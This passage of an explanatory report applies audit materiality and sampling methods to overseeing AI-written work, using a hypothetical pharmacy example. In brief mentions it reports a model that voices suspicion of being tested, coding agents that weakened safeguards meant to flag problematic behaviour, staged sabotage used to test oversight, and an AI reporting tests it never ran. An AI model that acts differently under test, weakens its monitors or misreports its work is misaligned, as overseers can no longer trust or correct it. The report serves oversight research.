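| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

The two correlations are averages from their experiments, in which simple classifiers read the internal activity of 15 openly available models. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. As the table shows, halving each checker's error rate helps more than switching to a different family. In the experiments, switching families only reduced how often both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

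Models are especially poor at checking their own work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. On average, the models approved 71% of their own wrong answers, and all six approved their own errors more often than another model's. When a model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, it made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. A narrower check worked better. The model first identified the visual detail that would settle the question, then looked for that detail without seeing the proposed answers. This cut the approval of wrong answers by 15 percentage points more than the best method that only hid the answer.

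Self-checks are more useful in programming, where an agent can run its code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that when an agent's check flagged an error, the error was real 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and agents fixed only about half of those they detected.

Bank guidance calls for checking whether models share data or methods, but finding that they do doesn't provide an independent checker. The Philippine banks in the Wirecard case were independent because they had their own records. For AI-written work, a laboratory test or a call to a supplier can provide the same independence, which a second language model often can't.

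### Track records that expire

An airline's maintenance this year probably resembles last year's, but an AI developer can replace the system behind a product in a day. On the visual puzzles in Morris and colleagues' example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, well below the human average, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, above the average. An overseer who kept sending reviewers to visual work because the old version was weak there would have been relying on outdated evidence. The maths score rose too, so neither benchmark shows a decline, but two benchmarks can't rule out a decline on other tasks.

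It can also be hard to tell how much of a change comes from the system. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

Bank supervisors met a slower version of this problem at Silicon Valley Bank, whose ratings no longer fit it after it grew. The usual remedy is to check again after a big change, as audit firms may do when they update an AI tool, but this would take a lot of expert work for a broadly capable system. The doctor read 90 of her patient summaries. Reading that many outputs for each of 50 kinds of task would take 4,500 expert checks, and repeating them for each new version, about every 110 days, would take roughly 15,000 checks a year.

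A track record can also become outdated even when the model stays the same, because people find new uses for it and the data it receives change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore argues that audits must continue for as long as a system is in use.

### Systems that recognise a test

In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had voiced suspicions that it was being tested, and had done so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. An overseer who sees good behaviour in a test can't tell how much of it to expect in real use, although the finding doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it detects no test.

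Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a manipulated test. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised laboratory conditions and cut emissions during tests. Researchers helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

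The FDA's surprise inspections are a poor model here, because an AI system can detect a test from the wording of a task, even without advance notice. The road measurements are a better precedent, because an overseer can also check work that the system did for real users. But she can't responsibly wait for a real user to ask for help with a biological weapon, so she still needs artificial tests for rare and dangerous requests.

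### Checkers who know less than the system

A drug inspector can check whether a factory followed a validated process, so she doesn't need to know how to invent a drug. Nobody has validated the process a language model uses to draft a lease, so the checker has to judge the lease itself.

A checker that is less accurate than the system it checks can do more harm than good. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and its judge can answer only 80. The judge approves only the answers that match its own. Its 20 errors include all five questions the system got wrong, and on three of those it gives the same wrong answer as the system. The judge will reject 17 answers, 15 of which are correct, and approve three of the system's five errors.

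Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and others that when a judge is no more capable than the system it grades, statistical corrections can at most halve the number of answers with known results that the overseer needs.

The effort needed to establish the right answer also varies widely. Software can check a formal proof with little effort, but a badly drafted lease clause may cause no trouble for ten years. Much expert work falls in between. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument that other work depended on, and revised 14 more, according to The Rundown AI.

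In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest type of error for both people and AI models to detect. Models caught 31% of omissions with general instructions and 79% when the instructions listed the types of error to look for, with the same rate of false alarms. A good checklist can therefore make up for some lack of skill, if its author knows what might be missing.

Auditors accept a plausible range when nobody can establish the right figure, and banks wait to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes. Waiting suits AI work only when the results arrive soon. When they arrive late, as with the hypothetical bank's deposit model, the older regimes offer no good method either.

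### Harms with no common unit

The furniture maker's auditor could add up different kinds of error because all of them were measured in pounds. An overseer of a general-purpose AI system has to compare errors that share no common unit, such as a missed allergy and a security hole in a bank's software.

Suppose an AI system's errors in drafting leases cost clients £2 million a year, and its errors in patient summaries cause one death every five years. If the overseer values a life at £5 million, the summaries do £1 million of expected harm a year, and the leases deserve more checking. If she values a life at £15 million, the summaries do £3 million of expected harm a year and deserve more checking than the leases. She can't work out which value to use from data on the system's performance.

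The FAA put different kinds of failure on one scale when it scored airlines' maintenance programmes, but all of those failures concerned aviation, and the people who set the scores knew the field. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest that AI safety may need separate definitions for each field, as financial and environmental law already have.

People within a single field can disagree about what counts as harm. The news organisation ProPublica accused a tool that predicts reoffending of bias because it wrongly labelled more Black defendants as high-risk. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for every group. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Even if each field had its own definition of harm, someone would still have to decide how to divide reviewers between medicine and law. Baldwin and Black found this kind of value judgment behind every regulator's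 priorities.

### What is easier than with a bank or factory

An AI developer can record everything its system produces, whereas an FDA inspector sees only a small part of a factory's work. For its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used AI to review its agents' past sessions, judge whether each task had succeeded and count how often a person stepped in. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the AI could determine, so it may have missed those that are hardest to judge.

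Records also let overseers learn from failures. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to trace each defect back to the review it went through and record how serious it was, how long it took to surface and whether people or software had checked the work. This comes too late to stop those defects, but it can show which checks are failing. The records are good evidence only if the system can't interfere with them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

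An overseer can give an AI system the same task again with one detail changed, whereas nobody can rerun a bank's year with higher interest rates. The overseer can also ask the system opposite questions, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger, an example from Gorbett and colleagues. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and the overseer can see this without knowing the right answer. With this method, Gorbett and colleagues could prove that at least 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false, when the true share was as high as 37%.

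Rerunning tasks exposes erratic mistakes better than consistent ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models with more consistent answers also repeated more known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their benchmark scores. Reruns may help most when a new version comes out. An overseer who has kept 4,500 tasks with expert-checked answers can give them all to the new version and have experts read only the answers that differ from the checked ones. This works until the tasks end up in the model's training data.

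An overseer can also mix tasks with known answers in with the real ones, which a financial auditor could hardly do with a client's invoices. The planted tasks have to look real, or the system may recognise them. The same method can test the people and software doing the checking. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for developers to tell an AI system to sabotage experiments, then see whether their oversight detects it. Like a test run of a standby pump, this can reveal a hidden failure before the safeguard is needed, and a developer can do it every day.

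## How could materiality and sampling be applied to an AI system's work?

An invented online pharmacy uses one AI system to write marketing copy, change its software, draft contract clauses and summarise how customers' medicines interact. The system produces 9,200 outputs a month, and the pharmacy's specialists have time to check 400. They could decide where those checks go in seven steps:

1. List everything that staff use the system for.
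2. Grade each use by exposure and purpose, as banks grade their models.
3. Set a tolerable error for each use.
4. Name the errors that matter at any size.
5. Divide the checks among the uses.
6. Choose some outputs at random within every use.
7. Check again when the system's version changes or someone finds a new use for it.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mainly the fifth step, but apparently not the whole.

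### What is at stake in each use

The pharmacy needs the list because an average over all uses would hide too many of the differences between them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers and programmers use the same model in very different ways, so an overall score should be interpreted carefully.

| Use | Outputs a month | Harm per error | Exposure if every output were wrong | Purpose |
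|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | 6,000 | £50 | £300,000 | Selling products |
| Code changes | 2,000 | £2,000 | £4 million | Running orders and records |
| Contract clauses | 1,000 | £5,000 | £5 million | Binding the company in law |
| Drug-interaction summaries | 200 | £200,000 | £40 million | Keeping patients safe |

Exposure doesn't depend on the error rate, so these grades stay valid when a new version of the system makes more or fewer mistakes. The harm figures are averages, and those for the summaries rest on someone's judgment of how to value an injury to a patient.

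Reviewers can supply rougher figures as they work. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 clinic notes over two months. They evaluated 356 notes, or 4.7%, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The same method would give the pharmacy an error rate for each use and show how harmful the errors could be, provided its reviewers picked the outputs at random.

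### How much error to tolerate

In a company's accounts, an error is material if it would change a reader's decision. The pharmacy's decision is whether to keep using the AI for a job. Suppose the AI saves £160 on each code change and each error costs £2,000. The saving disappears once 8% of changes are wrong, so 8% is a natural limit.

| Use | Saving per output | Tolerable error rate | Error-free checks needed |
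|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | £10 | 20% | 15 |
| Code changes | £160 | 8% | 38 |
| Contract clauses | £300 | 6% | 50 |
| Drug-interaction summaries | £60 | 0.03% | 10,000 |

Each number in the last column is 3, the confidence factor from monetary unit sampling, divided by the tolerable rate. If that many random checks turn up no errors, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than the tolerable rate.

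The limits assume that a person doing the same work would make no mistakes. If pharmacists get 0.5% of summaries wrong, the limit for the AI rises to 0.53%, but the pharmacy would still have to check about 570 summaries, nearly three months' output, and find no errors. A sample from one month's summaries therefore can't show that the AI is within the limit, so the pharmacy has to check every summary or stop using the AI to write them.

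Some errors are serious even when they lose little money. If a line of copy claims that a vitamin cures cancer, the pharmacy might pay £50 in refunds and also lose its licence. Code that exposes patients' records could also be treated as serious whatever the sum involved, as could any sign that the system has reported a test it never ran. The pharmacy could have software screen every output for these problems and send anything it flags to a person.

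Adams and colleagues describe exclusions of this kind in Meta's system for approving code changes without human review. A change needs human review, however low its risk score, if it touches open-source code or code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Meta also permanently blocks some automated tools that have caused failures or that work on sensitive areas. Its AI tools for routine code maintenance qualify only after they have gone 60 days without causing a failure in live services and have made enough changes in that time for the record to be informative.

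### Three ways to spend 400 checks

Suppose the pharmacy has estimated an error rate for each use, all checks cost the same, and a check catches any error present.

| Use | Error rate | Expected harm per output | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | 2% | £1 | £6,000 |
| Code changes | 5% | £100 | £200,000 |
| Contract clauses | 4% | £200 | £200,000 |
| Drug-interaction summaries | 1% | £2,000 | £400,000 |

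The simplest plan, uniform sampling, gives every output the same 4.3% chance of being checked. It catches 4.3% of the £806,000 of expected harm, or about £35,000, and most of its checks are of marketing copy.

The pharmacy could instead check outputs in order of expected harm, starting with the highest. It would check all 200 summaries and 200 of the clauses, and catch £440,000 of the expected harm.

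Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, has a different aim. It divides a fixed number of checks so as to estimate a total or an average as precisely as possible. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the rule as

$$n_h \propto N_h S_h$$

where *n* is the number of checks in group *h*, *N* is the number of outputs in it, and *S* is the standard deviation of harm from one output to the next. A group in which every output did the same harm would need only one check. If an output does harm *H* with probability *p* and otherwise none, then

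$$S = H\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

| Use | Spread of harm (*S*) | Outputs × spread | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | £7 | £42,000 | 4 |
| Code changes | £436 | £872,000 | 92 |
| Contract clauses | £980 | £980,000 | 104 |
| Drug-interaction summaries | £19,900 | £3,980,000 | 200 |

The formula would assign 271 checks to the summaries, but there are only 200 summaries. The pharmacy therefore checks every summary and divides the remaining 200 checks among the other uses in the same proportions.

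| | Uniform | Highest expected harm first | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on copy | 261 | 0 | 4 |
| Checks on code | 87 | 0 | 92 |
| Checks on clauses | 43 | 200 | 104 |
| Checks on summaries | 9 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected harm caught | £35,000 | £440,000 | £430,000 |
| Typical error in estimating total harm | £1.3 million | No estimate | £130,000 |

Checking the items with the highest expected harm first finds about ten errors, one fewer than uniform sampling, but prevents more than twelve times as much harm. If every error did the same harm, the best plan would be to use all 400 checks on code, which would find 20 errors instead of 11. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing how much harm an error would do, rather than where errors are common.

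Neyman allocation catches £10,000 less harm than the plan that puts harm first, but it gives the pharmacy a usable estimate of how much harm the system is causing. Uniform sampling gives a poor estimate because it includes only nine summaries, and one error among them would add millions of pounds to the estimated total.

In practice, some checks cost more than others. To catch the most harm, the pharmacy should rank outputs by expected harm per pound spent on checking. To get the best estimate instead, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's weight by the square root of the cost per check, so a group whose checks cost four times as much gets half as many.

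### If the code is worse than expected

Now suppose that 15% of code changes are faulty, instead of 5%. Code then causes £600,000 of harm a month, and an unchecked change is a bigger risk than an unchecked clause. Under the plan that puts harm first, the pharmacy never checks code, so it still catches £440,000 of harm and its checks don't reveal the change. A score based on its own past inspections fails in the same way.

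With 92 checks on code, the pharmacy would expect to find four or five errors if the error rate were 5%, and about 14 if it were 15%. If it investigates whenever it finds ten or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in 60 and notice the higher rate nine times in ten. With uniform sampling, which includes 87 checks on code, it would notice the higher rate nearly as often.

Neyman allocation also catches more harm in that month, about £448,000, because each check on code is now worth £300. It catches £10,000 less harm when the estimates are right and £8,000 more when the estimate for code is wrong. The warning is worth much more than either sum, because the pharmacy can stop using the AI for code until someone finds the fault.

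The pharmacy could also devote 360 checks to the work with the highest expected harm and choose another 40 items at random. If it drew those 40 from all the remaining work together, only about nine would be code changes, too few to tell a 5% error rate from a 15% one. It should instead draw a separate random sample within each use of the AI.

Neyman allocation can fail too, because it requires an estimate of the spread of harm in advance. Suppose the pharmacy estimates it from a pilot of ten summaries. With an error rate of 1%, there is a 90% chance that all ten are correct. If they are, the estimated spread is zero, and the formula assigns no checks to the use that carries half of the expected harm.

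Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of dividing checks among five simulated groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. Methods that relied on early estimates had squared errors roughly 4 to 79 times those of an ideal allocation, while dividing the checks equally gave no more than 1.5 times the ideal. Their own method randomly draws a value for each group's spread from the range the data allow, so it keeps returning to groups it has barely sampled. Its squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

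An organisation without a statistician would do better to start by giving each group an equal share of the checks than by using a sophisticated formula and a small pilot. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of checks for every group, because a method that aims for a precise average can neglect a small group that matters for safety or fairness. Under Neyman allocation, the pharmacy's marketing copy gets four checks. If its error rate rose to 20%, the most the pharmacy will tolerate, there would be a 41% chance that those four checks found no errors. Fifteen checks would reduce that chance to 4%, and moving the extra 11 from code or clauses would let through only another £1,100 to £2,200 of harm.

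### If checkers miss errors

If checkers miss half of the errors in what they read, every plan catches half as much harm, or about £17,500, £220,000 and £215,000. The order of the plans stays the same, but the best use of the 400 checks changes. After one reading, a summary still carries £1,000 of expected harm, so a second independent reading would catch another £500, while a first reading of a clause would catch only £100. The pharmacy would catch the most harm, £300,000, by reading every summary twice and no clauses.

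This plan depends on the second reader noticing errors that the first one missed. If both miss the same errors, the plan catches £200,000, less than before. It catches more than before as long as the second reader finds more than a tenth of what the first missed.

Clinical studies show that reviewers miss some kinds of error more than others. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the entry, but the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of speech tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that omissions can be harder to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there. Two pharmacists could therefore easily overlook the same missing drug interaction.

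The same applies to AI checkers. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) concludes that another checker is useful only if it adds information that the earlier ones lack. For the pharmacy, the second check might be to look up each pair of drugs in a database instead of rereading the summary.

Missed errors also make the alarm less likely to go off. If 15% of code changes are faulty and reviewers recognise half of the faults, they will find about seven in 92 checks, and the chance of finding at least ten falls from 90% to 15%. The pharmacy can correct for this if it measures what share of errors its reviewers miss, by giving them work with known errors in it.

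Reviewers may also read only part of a long output. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a partial check should reassure anyone. Suppose a document contains *n* claims, a reviewer checks *b* of them at random, and an unreliable document contains *f* false ones. An unreliable document passes with probability

$$q = \binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

If a share *p* of all documents is reliable, the chance that a document which passes is reliable is

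$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

Suppose half of all documents are reliable and each unreliable one contains two false claims. If a reviewer checks five of a document's ten claims and finds no false ones, the chance that the document is reliable rises from 50% to 82%. If the document has 80 claims, the same result from checking five raises the chance to only 53%, and the reviewer would have to check 40 to raise it to at least 80%.

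The furniture maker's auditor was looking for a fixed share of false pounds, so the sample size didn't depend on the number of customers. Here the number of false claims stays at two as the document grows, so the sample has to grow too. When one missing drug interaction in a summary could kill someone, the number of errors matters more than the share, so a pharmacist has to read the whole summary.

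### Errors with a common cause

The example also assumes that errors in different outputs are independent, but copies of one system tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that in 99 months out of 100 every summary is correct, and in the other month an outdated list of drugs makes all 200 wrong. The expected harm is still £400,000 a month, but reading one summary before the rest go out would reveal the fault as surely as reading all 200.

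However, a good record would mean much less. The pharmacy would have an 89% chance of a full year without errors, even though the same risk remained. If errors were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of one month without errors. A clean year is therefore strong evidence against scattered errors but almost no evidence against a rare fault that affects everything.

Shared causes also matter if reviewers save time by checking outputs in batches. Suppose the pharmacy's 92 code checks cover four changes from each of 23 AI agent sessions, and a fault in a session spoils all four. The sample then contains only 23 independent pieces of evidence. Reviewers avoid this problem if they draw the 92 changes at random from the full list for the month.

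*ASSERT* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing generative AI, gives a similar warning about its own results. The tool's margins of error assume that the test conversations are independent, but AI models write the test cases, play the users and judge the answers, so their errors can be correlated.

### New versions and new uses

Even with a large sample, reaching a firm conclusion takes time. If the pharmacy finds five errors in 92 code changes, its best estimate of the error rate is 5.4%, but the 95% upper limit is about 11%, above the 8% it can tolerate. At the same rate, it would need four months of checks, with 20 errors in 368 changes, to bring the limit just under 8%. Major models come out about every 110 days, so a new version might arrive before the pharmacy finished those checks.

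The pharmacy can at least find out quickly if a new version is much worse. Suppose an update raises the code error rate to 15% on the first of the month. If reviewers spread their 92 checks evenly over the month, they will find the tenth error after about 22 days on average. By then the pharmacy will have released nearly 1,400 unchecked changes, carrying more than £400,000 of harm. If reviewers instead check all of the first day's code changes, about 67, they will find ten errors on average by that evening. They should keep the remaining checks for later in the month, because the work may change.

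Tests on invented tasks can find faults before a new version goes into use, but they can't replace a sample of real work. *ASSERT* explains that a bigger set of generated cases gives a more precise result only for cases of that kind. If the generator never produces a situation, the system's behaviour in that situation can't affect the score.

New uses are harder to notice than new versions. The Federal Reserve's advice to review a model again when its use changes helps only if someone reports the change. Suppose the pharmacy's customer service staff start using the marketing tool to answer questions about doses, and 100 of the month's 6,000 pieces of copy are now medical advice. A random sample of four has a 6% chance of including any of that advice, and even a sample of 45 has only a 53% chance. Using software to sort all 6,000 by topic would be better, since the pharmacy can move the advice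 to a stricter grade once it knows the advice exists.

### How much does careful allocation save?

The pharmacy's checks became twelve times as effective because an error in one use is 4,000 times as serious as an error in another. Researchers who study how to allocate human review usually count every error equally and find much smaller gains.

Most of these studies try to use fewer human judgments to estimate how good an AI system is. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each exam question ten times, then grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. Sampling from these groups needed 22.9% fewer expert answers on average than uniform sampling. The method adds such a large constant to every group's weight that it hardly ever samples one group at more than 1.7 times the rate of another.

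Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a method that learns which tasks the AI does badly as human answers come in. It needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than uniform allocation in simulated data, but at most 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 questions. When they made the questions differ in importance and cost as well as difficulty, error was up to 40% lower than under uniform allocation.

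The other results are no larger. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports savings of up to 12.9% when the AI judge predicted people's ratings well on some items and badly on others. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) used targeted audits to decide which AI reviewer to trust, and needed 6.9% fewer verified answers on one test and 1.2% fewer on another. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) finds that automatic scores help allocate human work only if they show where people's judgments vary.

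Researchers who try to intercept errors find larger gains. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used an AI model to sort cancer patients' treatment histories into stages. Clinicians had already determined the right answers for 136 patients, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing whom to review. They counted how many patients a clinician would have to review to leave errors in no more than 5% of the group.

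| How to choose patients for review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which are wrong | 29.8% |
| How often clinicians had overruled the AI in similar cases | 44.6% |
| The AI's own stated confidence | 62.2% |
| At random | 81.9% |

Past corrections were a good guide to which cases needed review because the AI's errors clustered. Treatment changes that involved a transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but about a third of the errors. Routine switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of changes and only 5% of errors. The pharmacy could likewise record which kinds of clause its lawyers keep correcting. But the method doesn't include a random sample of cases for review, so it could be slow to detect a new kind of mistake in cases that clinicians rarely overrule.

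A model's confidence is least useful for choosing which answers to review when the model is sure of a wrong answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on financial questions, with enough reviewers to check 20% of the answers. Choosing answers by signals in the models' output caught 7–25% of the confident errors, while a random sample of the same size would have caught about 20%. Choosing them with classifiers that use the models' internal activity caught 26–40%.

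AI can also discard bad work before an expert sees it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie and Ye (2026) used a filter in which one component proposes errors in a solution and another decides which are real. They tuned the filter to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. It removed 52% of the invalid ones on one test and 34% on another, and a trained version removed 83% and 41%. This suits a search for good ideas, where losing one good idea in 20 is tolerable. It would work poorly for the pharmacy's summaries, where the danger is that faulty ones get through.

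Finding an error helps only if the reviewer can do something about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore score each answer as

$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{chance it is wrong} \times \text{ease of repair} \times \text{impact}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

The study tested the score on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost entirely wrong answers. But reviewers could use the available evidence to repair only about 43 of the errors on the risk list, compared with 102 on the review-value list. Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The study doesn't count withholding a bad answer as a benefit, although a pharmacist would withhold a doubtful summary, so ease of repair should count for less wherever a reviewer can block the output.

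### Checking the people who approve the work

All these methods check outputs. Bodkin and colleagues instead propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. They designed the audits for companies that develop advanced AI.

An independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. At the meeting, team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them has to show that they understand it. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers can't yet do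 that.

The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. If a team fails repeatedly, the company must suspend that team's right to release anything, withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

Auditors would choose some work because of warning signs, such as a fall in human review, and some at random. They could skip a piece chosen for its warning signs if the written record shows that people understood it, but they would have to audit every piece chosen at random. This keeps the random sample intact, which the company needs to tell whether people's understanding is getting worse. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to find at least one failure.

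| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A company could manage 17 random audits every three months. If people did not understand a quarter of the company's work, those audits would almost certainly reveal the problem. When failures are rarer, the auditors have to rely more on warning signs. Whatever the failure rate, random audits will miss most individual failures, as the doctor's sample of patient summaries does. The failed work they miss goes ahead, unless people take more care because they might have to explain themselves. Bodkin and colleagues expect this effect but have not measured it, and they have not yet tried the audits at a company.

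The table also assumes that failures are independent. This assumption matters little if auditors sample from a list of all the company's work, but preparing for an audit takes time, so they may be tempted to examine several pieces by a team they already know. Suppose one team in four understands none of its work and the others understand all of theirs. Nine audits spread at random across the company have a 92% chance of finding a failure, compared with 25% for nine audits of one randomly chosen team.
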